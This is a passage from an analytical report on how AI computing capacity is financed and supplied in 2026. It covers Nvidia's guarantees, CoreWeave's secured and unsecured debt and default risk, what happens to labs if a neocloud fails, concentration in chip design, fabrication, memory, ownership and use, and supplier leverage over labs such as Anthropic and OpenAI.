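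The guaranty also does not protect lenders against unfinished buildings. If OpenAI fails during construction, Nvidia does not have to cover any loss in value until SB Energy meets the readiness conditions. If finishing a building no longer makes financial sense, Nvidia and SB Energy can agree to abandon it, which ends Nvidia's guaranty for that building. The lenders would then have to recover what they could from SB Energy and the unfinished site.

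### SpaceX's Saturn Funding Trust

SpaceX's Saturn Funding Trust also finances chips, but its notes' credit rating depends on the lessee's need for the chips rather than on a supplier's guarantee. A company in financial trouble will usually try to keep the equipment it needs to earn money. Under US bankruptcy law, it can generally keep leased equipment only if it makes up missed payments and continues to pay. Investors who own essential chips may therefore receive their rent even when other creditors take losses.

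SpaceX also has stronger credit than Anthropic. Fitch rated SpaceX's ordinary unsecured notes BBB+, three notches above Anthropic's BB+, and cited more than $90 billion of available funds, according to AllMind AI's *SpaceX receives BBB+ rating from Fitch for notes offering*. Investors in Anthropic's B notes also depend on a lab's need for its chips, but they charge 8.5% and get paid last.

But the lessee's need for chips can change. Fitch counted growing revenue from AI computing among SpaceX's strengths, and much of that revenue comes from an easily canceled contract with Anthropic. If Anthropic left and SpaceX could neither use the chips for its own Grok models nor find another customer, it would have less reason to keep paying for all of them.

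## Why does the supply chain rely on firms with weak credit, and what happens when lenders withdraw?

Fitch, Moody's and S&P all rate CoreWeave as junk, yet Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI rent computing capacity from it. Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power, but they and the labs rent from firms with weaker credit when they cannot build capacity fast enough or would rather not borrow to build it.

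### What the weaker firms contribute

Developers such as TeraWulf and Cipher have sites with power. Epoch AI points out that empty land is no substitute for a site with a large grid connection, permits and equipment. Anthropic and Fluidstack used several developers so that work could proceed at five sites at once.

Neoclouds add data-center capacity quickly. CoreWeave doubled its active power to more than 1.7 GW in the first nine months of 2026 and has contracts for over 4.6 GW in total.

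These firms also take on debt. CoreWeave expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and construction in 2026, about three times its expected revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion. Customers that rent the equipment owe years of payments, but CoreWeave must raise the money to buy it. When a contract ends, CoreWeave must find another user, and it takes the loss if rents have fallen.

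Few young companies can take on this much risk without help from a stronger one. Nishball and colleagues describe a circular problem. Lenders want to see an investment-grade customer or guarantor. Customers want proof that the neocloud can pay the deposits on its chips, but the shareholders who would supply that money want to see customers and lenders first, as do landlords. Private equity firms sometimes solve this by bringing the parties together, and Nvidia's guarantees serve the same purpose.

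### How CoreWeave borrows at two prices

In March 2026, a CoreWeave subsidiary arranged a loan of up to $8.5 billion at about 5.9%, backed by chips and a contract with Meta. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which have no claim on particular assets, yielded about 10%. At those rates, annual interest on $8.5 billion would be about $502 million with the collateral and $850 million without it, a difference of roughly $348 million.

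The actual saving is somewhat smaller. The 5.9% rate applies to the $4.0 billion fixed-rate part of the loan, although the floating-rate part cost about the same. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) puts the loan's effective rate, including fees, at 7%. That reduces the difference to about $255 million a year if the loan is fully drawn, and CoreWeave had drawn only $1.26 billion by the end of March.

The lenders rely on more than Meta's payments. They have first claim on the subsidiary's shares and nearly all its assets, according to the terms CoreWeave (2026) disclosed. The subsidiary must hold enough cash to cover about three months of debt payments and running costs, and the loan restricts what it can pay out to its parent. Meta's own five-year bonds yielded about 5.0%, so the lenders charged only 0.9 percentage points extra for the risk that CoreWeave would fail to deliver.

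Other loans are priced between these two. In May, CoreWeave borrowed $3.1 billion against chips at 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans, or roughly 8% in total.

Secured loans make the unsecured bonds riskier. The best chips and contracts belong to subsidiaries with their own lenders, and the parent's bondholders depend on what is left after those lenders are paid.

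CoreWeave's total debt rose from $25.1 billion at the end of March to $35.6 billion in June, and then to $46.9 billion by its third-quarter report. Interest equaled 23% of revenue that quarter, and CoreWeave expects to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest in the fourth. Its operations earned $2.26 billion in the third quarter before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, enough to cover its interest bill 2.7 times. But this measure leaves out the declining value of its chips, which CoreWeave will eventually have to replace.

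The short seller Jim Chanos puts CoreWeave's pretax return on invested capital at 2% to 3%, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). A company that borrows at 6% or more cannot operate on that return indefinitely. But some of the capital is invested in data centers that have not opened, so the return should rise as they start earning rent. CoreWeave expects to reach an adjusted profit in the first half of 2028.

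### Long building leases and shorter customer contracts

CoreWeave leases many of its buildings for 15 years or more, while its customer contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025. At the end of March 2026, it had agreed to pay $40.7 billion on leases that had not yet started, with terms of five to sixteen years.

That total excludes a 525 MW site that CoreWeave has taken under a sixteen-year lease, for a total of $18.7 billion to $19.6 billion in rent. If the rent is spread evenly, CoreWeave owes about $1.2 billion a year, and it would still owe roughly $13 billion when a five-year customer contract ended.

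*Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Business Times, reports that some investors compare CoreWeave with WeWork, which took long leases on offices and rented out desks for short periods. They worry that Meta and Microsoft may not need CoreWeave's space later, or that the buildings will be out of date by then. CoreWeave rejects the comparison and says its complex financing reflects discipline.

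The comparison with WeWork is only partly fair. WeWork's members could leave at short notice, whereas CoreWeave's main customers have signed multi-year take-or-pay contracts. Rent is also a small part of what a neocloud charges, estimated at about a tenth for Lambda's Beacon Point site. CoreWeave could therefore cut its prices sharply and still cover its rent, as long as it had already paid off its chips.

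The chips may not be paid off by the time customer contracts end. In August, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average only three. For roughly the final two years of the loan, the lenders depend on CoreWeave to renew those contracts or find new customers. Moody's rated the loan two notches below investment grade, and Fitch rated it one notch below. CoreWeave presented the loan as a way to serve ordinary companies, which tend to want shorter contracts.

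### The sell-off in October and November 2026

Lenders had become much more willing to finance CoreWeave's projects in the first half of the year. In June, the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds for a CoreWeave data center at 7%, down from 10% the previous November (Stan 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). CoreWeave sold unsecured bonds the same month at a yield of 9.675%.

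By mid-October those bonds yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). A bond's yield rises when its price falls, because a new buyer pays less for the same future payments. Investors were worried about CoreWeave's debt, rising interest rates and delays to data-center projects. Market prices implied a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would default.

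Nebius, another neocloud, also had trouble raising money. Its chief executive, Arkady Volozh, said that debt markets and asset-backed financing had temporarily dried up, Asianet Newsable reported. Nebius turned to advance payments from customers and a $3.5 billion loan from Citi. That loan falls due in October 2027, so Nebius will have to refinance it long before it earns back what it spends on chips.

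Good third-quarter results lifted CoreWeave's shares by almost 20% on November 11, but on November 25 the cost of insuring its debt rose by a record amount, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded 18%, and the implied chance of default within five years passed 70%.

This last figure comes from credit default swaps, a form of insurance on debt. The yearly premium is roughly the yearly rate of default multiplied by the share of the debt that creditors would lose, which traders usually assume is 60%. A 70% chance of default over five years means a continuous default rate of about 24% a year, which gives a yearly premium of about 14%.

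CoreWeave's unsecured creditors might recover less than 40%, because other lenders have first claim on many of its chips. The same premium would then imply a lower chance of default.

| Share that creditors recover | Chance of default within five years, at a 14.4% premium |
|---|---|
| 40% | 70% |
| 20% | 59% |
| Nothing | 51% |

Even these figures are probably too high as forecasts, because insurance sellers charge extra for taking the risk, but they still show serious doubt about the company.

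### The chip-backed loan in December

A week after that record rise, CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion through a separate company, with the loan again backed by chips for Meta. Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion. The rate was 3 percentage points above the benchmark, a quarter of a point less than the banks had first offered, according to 聯合新聞網's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*, a Taiwanese summary of a Bloomberg report.

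The loan probably yields about 7%. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032 yielded about 16.7% at the start of that week, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*. The gap between the two rates had grown from about 4 percentage points in March to almost 10. On $4.35 billion, that is roughly $420 million a year in interest.

Nearly all of that change came from the unsecured debt, because lenders had lost confidence in CoreWeave but not in Meta's payments. The yield on that debt rose by about 7 points between June and early December, while the margin on loans backed by Meta rose by only 0.75 points between March and December.

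The successful loan also helped the unsecured bonds. Those due in 2032 traded at 79.25 cents on the dollar on December 3, up from a low of 71.75 cents the week before. Insuring CoreWeave's debt still cost more than twice as much as in June.

CoreWeave can manage without new unsecured debt for a while. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). The company instead expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. It had spent $30.65 billion by the end of September, and its full-year forecast implies spending about $6.4 billion to $8.4 billion more in the fourth quarter. The prepayments and deposits would cover that if they arrived on time.

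### Why strong demand has not reassured bondholders

CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by a further 10% before the quarter ended, or 37.5% in total. It reported that rents for its older Ampere and Hopper chips rose by 30% to 50% from one quarter to the next. Nvidia likewise reported that Hopper rentals were renewed at up to twice their original price. CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, grew from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September.

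Given these figures, an immediate collapse is unlikely. If a customer left today, CoreWeave could rent the chips to someone else, probably for more money. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but had chosen to hold some back.

Bondholders, however, need CoreWeave to stay solvent until 2031 or 2032. Higher rents help it only when it has chips that are free to rent out, and most of its capacity is already under multiyear contracts. CoreWeave also earns the revenue in its backlog only if it finishes the data centers and keeps them running. It therefore needs to keep borrowing to collect much of the revenue that is supposed to repay its debts.

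The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz told Observer that nobody knows how long providers can keep charging high rents. The price of tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell usage, fell by nearly 60% between May and November, but rents rose because usage grew so quickly. If that growth slowed while new data centers were still opening, rents could fall just as CoreWeave's older contracts expired.

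### Is finance the limit on frontier compute?

Two assessments from mid-2026 seem to conflict. In July, Nishball and colleagues wrote that financing had become one of the most significant obstacles to making large-scale computing "broadly available to everyone." They said the main limit had been data centers in 2025 and chips in early 2026. In August, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the binding constraint on frontier compute, at least in the near term.

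The two claims concern different customers. Epoch AI looked at Anthropic, which had large suppliers willing to share the risk. Nishball and colleagues wrote mainly about startups and other companies without such suppliers. Events in the autumn support both claims. Lenders competed for a loan backed by Meta, and SpaceX raised $40 billion to buy Nvidia chips, while Nebius found debt markets closed and Firmus abandoned its share sale.

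Epoch AI's conclusion has held up so far for the labs themselves. Anthropic had no trouble selling shares in November, during the sell-off. But much of the debt Epoch AI studied dates from early 2026, when lenders were more confident. The conclusion also depends on suppliers being willing to give guarantees, and Nvidia said in November that it was "rigorously evaluating" new ones.

Nscale and Lambda, whose contracts make up almost 10% of Anthropic's total commitments, both need outside money to provide that future capacity. If either company fails to raise it, Anthropic will have to find a replacement in a market that is already short of chips.

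Finance could become a tighter limit later. Nishball and colleagues expect AI companies and their suppliers to owe more than $7 trillion by 2029, out of about $11.1 trillion invested from 2024 to 2029. They doubt that hyperscalers can guarantee that much debt. They assume that the building boom continues, so their forecast estimates how much credit the boom would require, not how much lenders will provide.

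For now, financing affects who supplies the labs more than how much computing they get. Companies with strong credit, or with a customer like Meta, can still borrow. If other companies cannot, labs will depend more on hyperscalers and on Nvidia's support.

### What a neocloud's insolvency would do to a lab

If CoreWeave or a similar company failed, the chips would still exist, and the effect on the labs that use them would depend mostly on whether the capacity was already running.

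| State of the capacity | What creditors would probably do | Likely effect on the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Keep it running, because idle chips earn nothing | Little or no interruption, but perhaps a new price |
| Built, with chips still to install | Look for a new operator and more money | Months of delay |
| Under construction | Finish the building only if they expect a tenant | A long delay or cancellation |
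| Not started | Leave the project | The lab must find capacity elsewhere |

Chip lenders have a strong position at a running site. If a CoreWeave subsidiary defaulted on a loan like the one from March, its lenders could take over the whole subsidiary, including the chips. They would have good reason to keep the machines on so that the customer kept paying. The required cash reserve would give them about three months to find a new operator.

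The chip lenders would also need the landlord's cooperation. CoreWeave's bank guarantees, mostly for leases, came to $314 million at the end of March, about 3% of the $10 billion of lease obligations on its balance sheet. Its landlords could therefore lose a lot of rent if CoreWeave failed, and some have borrowed heavily to build for it. A landlord could try to charge the chip lenders more for the space, but it would also lose money if the building stood empty.

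Some contracts let a stronger company take over. Google can step in as tenant at Lake Mariner, and Broadcom can take over the lease of Anthropic's TPUs. The published terms of Anthropic's neocloud contracts mention no such right for Anthropic. Without that right, a lab would have to wait while lenders, landlords and perhaps a court decided who would run the site.

If a neocloud fails, the price a lab pays could rise or fall. A company that reorganizes under US bankruptcy law can usually choose which contracts to keep, with the court's approval. When rents are high, the neocloud might drop an older, cheaper contract and offer the chips at the market rate. This could have doubled a lab's bill for Hopper chips in late 2026. When rents are low, the lab could demand a discount, because few other customers would want the space.

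A lab could also lose its prepayments if a neocloud went bankrupt. CoreWeave reported $7.5 billion of deferred revenue at the end of March, most of it presumably customer payments for services not yet delivered. Unless a customer had negotiated security, it would have to claim its money back alongside the unsecured bondholders. As neoclouds replace loans with prepayments, their customers take on credit risk that lenders no longer want.

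The effect on unfinished sites would be worse. Moody's notes that a finished building may still lack power, and that one with power may need months of testing and installation before it earns money. If a neocloud runs out of money at any of these stages, the lab has no working capacity at that site. The lab could replace a large site quickly only by paying high short-term prices.

In a milder case in November 2025, a developer fell behind schedule on a CoreWeave site. CoreWeave cut its 2025 capital spending forecast from at least $20 billion to no more than $14 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the customer accepted later delivery and end dates, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. A customer that needs capacity may prefer to wait, but can do so only if the neocloud has enough money to finish.

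CoreWeave warns in its 2025 annual report that it may be unable to raise the money it needs to serve customers who have already signed, and that its landlords may be unable to finance their buildings. A lab can therefore lose capacity because of a credit problem at a company it has no contract with.

CoreWeave's failure alone would not cripple the leading labs. The company accounts for about 3% of OpenAI's signed contracts with known amounts and less than 1% of Anthropic's commitments. The greater danger is that lenders would then refuse to lend to Nscale, Lambda and other companies with unfinished sites.

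### How far the losses could spread

Almost every major mutual fund company, insurer and private equity firm has bought AI debt, according to The Business Times. The extra interest that investors demand on risky AI debt rose by more than 50% in the six months to October, according to figures from Barclays.

Oracle, OpenAI's largest supplier by contract value, was also affected. It arranged $38 billion of bank loans for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin and planned to use profits from the Wisconsin site to help repay the Texas debt. The Wisconsin site was due to open by 2028 but now looks unlikely to open before 2029, a year before the debt falls due. Some of that debt has traded at about 90 cents on the dollar. Debt for Oracle's New Mexico project has sold for about 80 cents because Oracle is struggling to get state permits for enough power.

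SoftBank has borrowed to invest in OpenAI. In September, it raised $11 billion at interest rates of nearly 10%, and the cost of insuring its debt rose from less than 2.7% of the insured amount at the start of the year to more than 4%. SoftBank says its assets have grown as fast as its debt.

Many of these debts depend on the same few customers. If OpenAI failed, Oracle and CoreWeave would lose a large customer, SoftBank would lose much of its investment, and Nvidia might have to pay on its Ohio guarantee. An insurer that held debt from several of these companies would be less diversified than it appeared. Nishball and colleagues forecast $7 trillion of AI debt for 2029, which would be more than half the size of the US market for mortgage-backed debt.

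Lenders have not treated all borrowers alike, which limits the danger for now. Meta and Alphabet have paid only modestly more interest on recent debt. Companies with existing data centers could even benefit if lenders stopped financing new ones. John Lloyd of the asset manager Janus Henderson argues that slower financing makes existing AI infrastructure more valuable, because less new capacity will compete with it. Labs would then pay higher rents.

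## How concentrated is the supply of AI chips, and at which layer?

If lenders stop financing the weaker firms, labs will depend more on a few large suppliers. The number of large suppliers varies by layer. One company manufactures most AI chips, two design most of them, and three make the special memory they need. Five companies own most of the finished capacity, and no single lab uses much more than a tenth of it.

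Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage market share and add the results, so a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Layer | Largest companies | What the share counts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia 65%, Google 18% | Computing power of all AI chips delivered by the end of 2025 | 4,550–4,840 |
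| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5% | Revenue of contract chipmakers, April to June 2026 | About 5,350 |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Number of major suppliers, 2026 | At least 3,333 |
| Ownership | Five hyperscalers, 71% together | Computing power owned at the end of 2025 | 1,150–1,600 |
| Use | Five frontier labs, about 38% together | Computing power in operation at the end of 2025 | Probably below 1,100 |

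### Design

The design shares come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which converts every chip into H100 equivalents by comparing its peak 8-bit operations per second with those of Nvidia's H100. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure ignores differences in memory and software, and most estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

Nvidia's share contributes 4,225 points to the index and Google's adds 324, for a total of 4,549. The other designers, mainly Amazon, AMD and Huawei, would add at most 289 points even if a single company held their entire 17%. The index is therefore at least two and a half times the threshold.

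These shares cover all chips delivered since 2022, including any since retired. Shares of current sales can differ, because a fast-growing company supplies a larger share of new chips than of old ones. However, the stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old.

In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia delivered 65.5% of new capacity, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google delivered about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei delivered 3% to 5% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration for that quarter is about 4,820. Google's share of new capacity was higher than its share of the total stock, and the gain apparently came from the smaller designers rather than Nvidia.

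Nvidia probably kept its position in 2026. It reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October, 110% more than a year earlier. Chips have historically provided about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so the computing power Nvidia delivered may have grown about 2.7-fold. Epoch AI estimates that new capacity from all chip designers has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

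Supply is more concentrated for companies that buy chips than for those that rent them, because Google and Amazon kept nearly all their own chips in 2025 and rented them out. Excluding those two companies, Nvidia made up 89% of deliveries in the last quarter, and the index rises to about 8,000. A lab can rent Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, but a neocloud buying chips in 2025 had to choose between Nvidia and AMD.

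### Fabrication and packaging

TSMC held a record 72.5% of the global contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. These shares cover all chips made under contract, including those for phones and televisions.

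TSMC made at least 83% of the stock of AI chips, since it manufactures the chips of both Nvidia and Google, the two designers that account for that 83%. Google buys its chips, called TPUs, through Broadcom. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the overall architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. An 83% share alone gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of nearly 6,900.

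A lab that switches from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs still depends on TSMC, which makes both. TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometer production lines, which serve AI customers, were full in the second quarter. In the third quarter, high-performance computing, a category that includes AI, brought in 68% of TSMC's $46.7 billion revenue, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC spent $40.6 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of the year.

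After fabrication, a packaging company joins the processor and its memory on a base called a substrate. TSMC does some of this packaging itself. A handful of companies make the substrates. Nvidia has reserved capacity at Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, three of the five largest substrate makers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. One company, KYEC of Taiwan, tests nearly all of Nvidia's chips.

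### Memory

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The three major suppliers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A market divided among three companies would score at least 3,333 on the index, with the minimum reached when their shares are equal.

Memory became one of the tightest limits on AI chips in 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in August that demand would support sales growth of much more than 70% the next year, but "our supply allows us to confidently deliver 70%." Asianet Newsable's *Memory Stocks Surge Overnight After Nvidia More Than Doubles Purchases* reports that he named memory as a key constraint. Nvidia has since raised its growth forecast to 75%, partly because it expects to secure more manufacturing capacity. It still expects demand to exceed supply until at least early 2028, according to Manufacturing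 Dive.

### Nvidia's advance purchases

Nvidia has responded to the shortage by ordering years ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, and it attributed both increases mainly to memory. The commitments also cover wafers and packaging at TSMC. Nvidia expects to pay $69 billion by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion the year after and $26 billion later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

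The $203 billion in commitments is about what Nvidia would need to spend to meet its own forecast. Growth of 75% would bring revenue to roughly $740 billion in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. At the 72% to 73% gross margin Nvidia expects, the goods would cost it about $200 billion to $208 billion. Some of the committed money may pay for later production, but Nvidia appears to have already reserved most of what it plans to sell that year.

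Large orders also bring lower prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that in 2027 SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit for the newest type of HBM, and charge AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google $3.70 to $4.10 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*). At the midpoints of these ranges, a chip with 288 gigabytes of this memory would cost a competitor about $1,700 more to build than it would cost Nvidia.

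The effect on the amount rivals can buy is less clear. While factories are full, memory reserved for Nvidia cannot go into a TPU. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst who claims that a TPU shortage forced Google to buy many Nvidia GPUs. If so, Nvidia gained sales it would otherwise have lost to Google's own chips.

But Nvidia's money also pays for factories that suppliers might not otherwise build. Nvidia is advancing $1.1 billion to KYEC for new testing facilities and billions of dollars to Ibiden, whose plant in Ono, Japan, is to triple its capacity. Nvidia gets a claim on the new output, which may leave more of the suppliers' existing capacity for other customers. Much of the new substrate capacity will not be ready until 2028, so rivals would have to wait for any extra supply.

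Tom's Hardware goes too far in describing the strategy as effectively denying rivals enough production capacity. Google increased its share of deliveries in late 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that customers other than Nvidia could take more than 70% of TSMC's capacity in 2028.

The commitments are risky for Nvidia too. Huang reportedly told senior executives in August that he was worried about the volume of wafers and memory Nvidia had promised to buy while large cloud companies were turning to other chips. If demand for its GPUs fell short, Nvidia would have to pay for components it could not use, or persuade its suppliers to sell them to someone else.

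### Ownership

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The Daily Upside dated the 71% figure to April 2026, but the data only run through the end of 2025.

Few companies publish how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates how many the chip designers sold by dividing their revenue by estimated prices. It then allocates those chips among buyers. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half and checks the result against the customers' capital spending. For 2025, it assigns about 21% of Nvidia's data-center sales to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle.

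Hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less per server than neoclouds, so Epoch AI raises its chip counts for hyperscalers by 3% to 6%. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. Epoch AI notes that the TPUs make Google the largest owner, with about a quarter of the world total.

Meta holds roughly 10%, which leaves about 36% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The ownership index stays between about 1,150 and 1,600 however those three divide it, as long as no company outside the five holds much more than CoreWeave's 4%. Ownership is therefore much less concentrated than design or manufacturing.

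Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also uses "ownership" loosely, sometimes listing a technology company as the owner of chips that the company owns jointly with outside investors or has pledged to lenders.

### Use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

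| Developer | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents. About 20 million had been sold by then, but some were not yet installed. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running and the five labs used 38% of them. If it took six months, 12 million were running and the labs' share was 51%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the share was probably below half. The rest went to smaller AI developers, advertising and recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and other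 fields.

OpenAI used about 11% of the 16 million. The index cannot exceed the largest percentage share multiplied by 100, so the index for use is below about 1,100 unless another user had a larger share than OpenAI.

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly solid. The company disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million chips. For Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. A competitor's guess is weaker evidence, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error.

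The owners and users of AI chips differ because cloud companies rent out much of what they own. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems. Meta likewise needs many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. A list of the largest owners would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three largest frontier users.

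Use of AI chips may become more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total AI computing power tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total, and their computing power kept quadrupling each year while the total tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. As the two labs' share neared 100%, their growth would depend on how fast TSMC and the memory makers could expand.

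### Do neoclouds and outside TPU sales disperse supply?

Neoclouds increase the number of companies that own AI chips. CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, equivalent to 852,000 H100s. Dozens of smaller neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips that do not belong to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or SpaceX.

Nvidia's recent sales suggest that this group is growing. Customers other than hyperscalers accounted for 45% of its data-center sales in the July 2026 quarter, up from 41% a year earlier, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026). In the quarter to October 2026, they bought $47.5 billion of its data-center products, or 44% of the total. That was up from about 31% a year earlier, but the earlier share was unusually low, so the increase exaggerates the trend. These customers also include industrial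 companies and other businesses that do not rent out chips.

Adding more neoclouds does little to make chip design less concentrated, because most of them buy from Nvidia. A lab that moves from Microsoft to CoreWeave rents from a different company but often keeps the same type of chip. If neoclouds grew faster than Google's and Amazon's chip programs, chip ownership would become more dispersed while chip design became more concentrated.

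In the second quarter of 2026, Google delivered TPU systems to customers' own data centers for the first time. Tunguz (2026) reports that Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the revenue was small and that most of it would come in 2027. Anthropic's $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom show how large the market for TPUs outside Google could become.

These sales give buyers a second major designer. If Google's share of the stock rose by ten percentage points and Nvidia's fell by the same amount, the design index would fall by about 740 points, to roughly 3,800, not counting the smaller designers. That is still more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

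Selling TPUs to other companies could also disperse ownership, since those chips would no longer count toward Google's quarter of the total. But the buyers would still depend on Google, the world's largest owner of AI computing power, for their chips. TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs also need the same TSMC production lines and the same three memory suppliers, so a shortage at either layer would limit the supply of both.

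## What power do suppliers have over the labs, and does competition law limit it?

A supplier has private leverage over a lab when it can change the lab's conduct by giving, withholding or repricing capacity. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and doubled the five-hour usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, for paying customers, according to Thubron in *SpaceX will help power Claude with 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*. It also stopped lowering the limits at peak hours on two plans. If SpaceX took the capacity back, Anthropic might have to reverse those changes or train less.

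### Suppliers that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, own part of the company, sell its Claude models to their cloud customers, and develop competing models. Anthropic told investors that relying on so few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest" and could reduce its access to compute, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic warns in its public prospectus that cloud companies might favor their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

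These companies could also hurt Anthropic's sales. Amazon and Google brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Cloud providers accounted for 48% in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Reuters calculates that in 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar they brought in. They also collect customers' payments, and at the end of that year they were responsible for 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

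SpaceX also competes with Anthropic. In July 2026 it launched Grok 4.5, marketed as a faster and much cheaper alternative to the leading models. SpaceX says it has enough capacity for its own models and its customers, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

### Allocation of scarce chips

When chips are short, the seller decides who gets them first. Nvidia has acknowledged giving priority to customers it thinks will use its chips quickly, according to *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025). This is a sensible way to avoid idle chips, but customers cannot easily check whether Nvidia also considers other factors, such as whether they buy from its competitors.

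Nvidia's allocation of chips affects the labs mostly through their cloud companies. If Nvidia delivered late to Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale or Lambda, for example, Anthropic would lose capacity it rents from that company. Google and Amazon have more direct control, because each can divide its own chips between its models and a lab's.

### Exclusive sites

Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus requires the site to use Nvidia systems. OpenAI can still install AMD's chips, or those it is designing with Broadcom, at other sites. The first 4.25 GW in Ohio is about 13% to 15% of the 28 to 32 GW that OpenAI has planned with the three suppliers.

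The restriction will matter more as the chips age. Futurum expects the site to outlast five or more generations of chips. Each time OpenAI replaces the chips, Nvidia will face no competing bid for that campus, so OpenAI could resist a high price mainly by delaying the upgrade or putting new capacity elsewhere.

Futurum argues that credit now partly determines which chips OpenAI uses, since AMD has no financing platform comparable to Nvidia's. A competitor could therefore offer a better chip and still lose the site. Google also uses credit this way, though for much smaller amounts. It has guaranteed rent at the Fluidstack sites that will house Anthropic's TPUs.

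### The right to cancel

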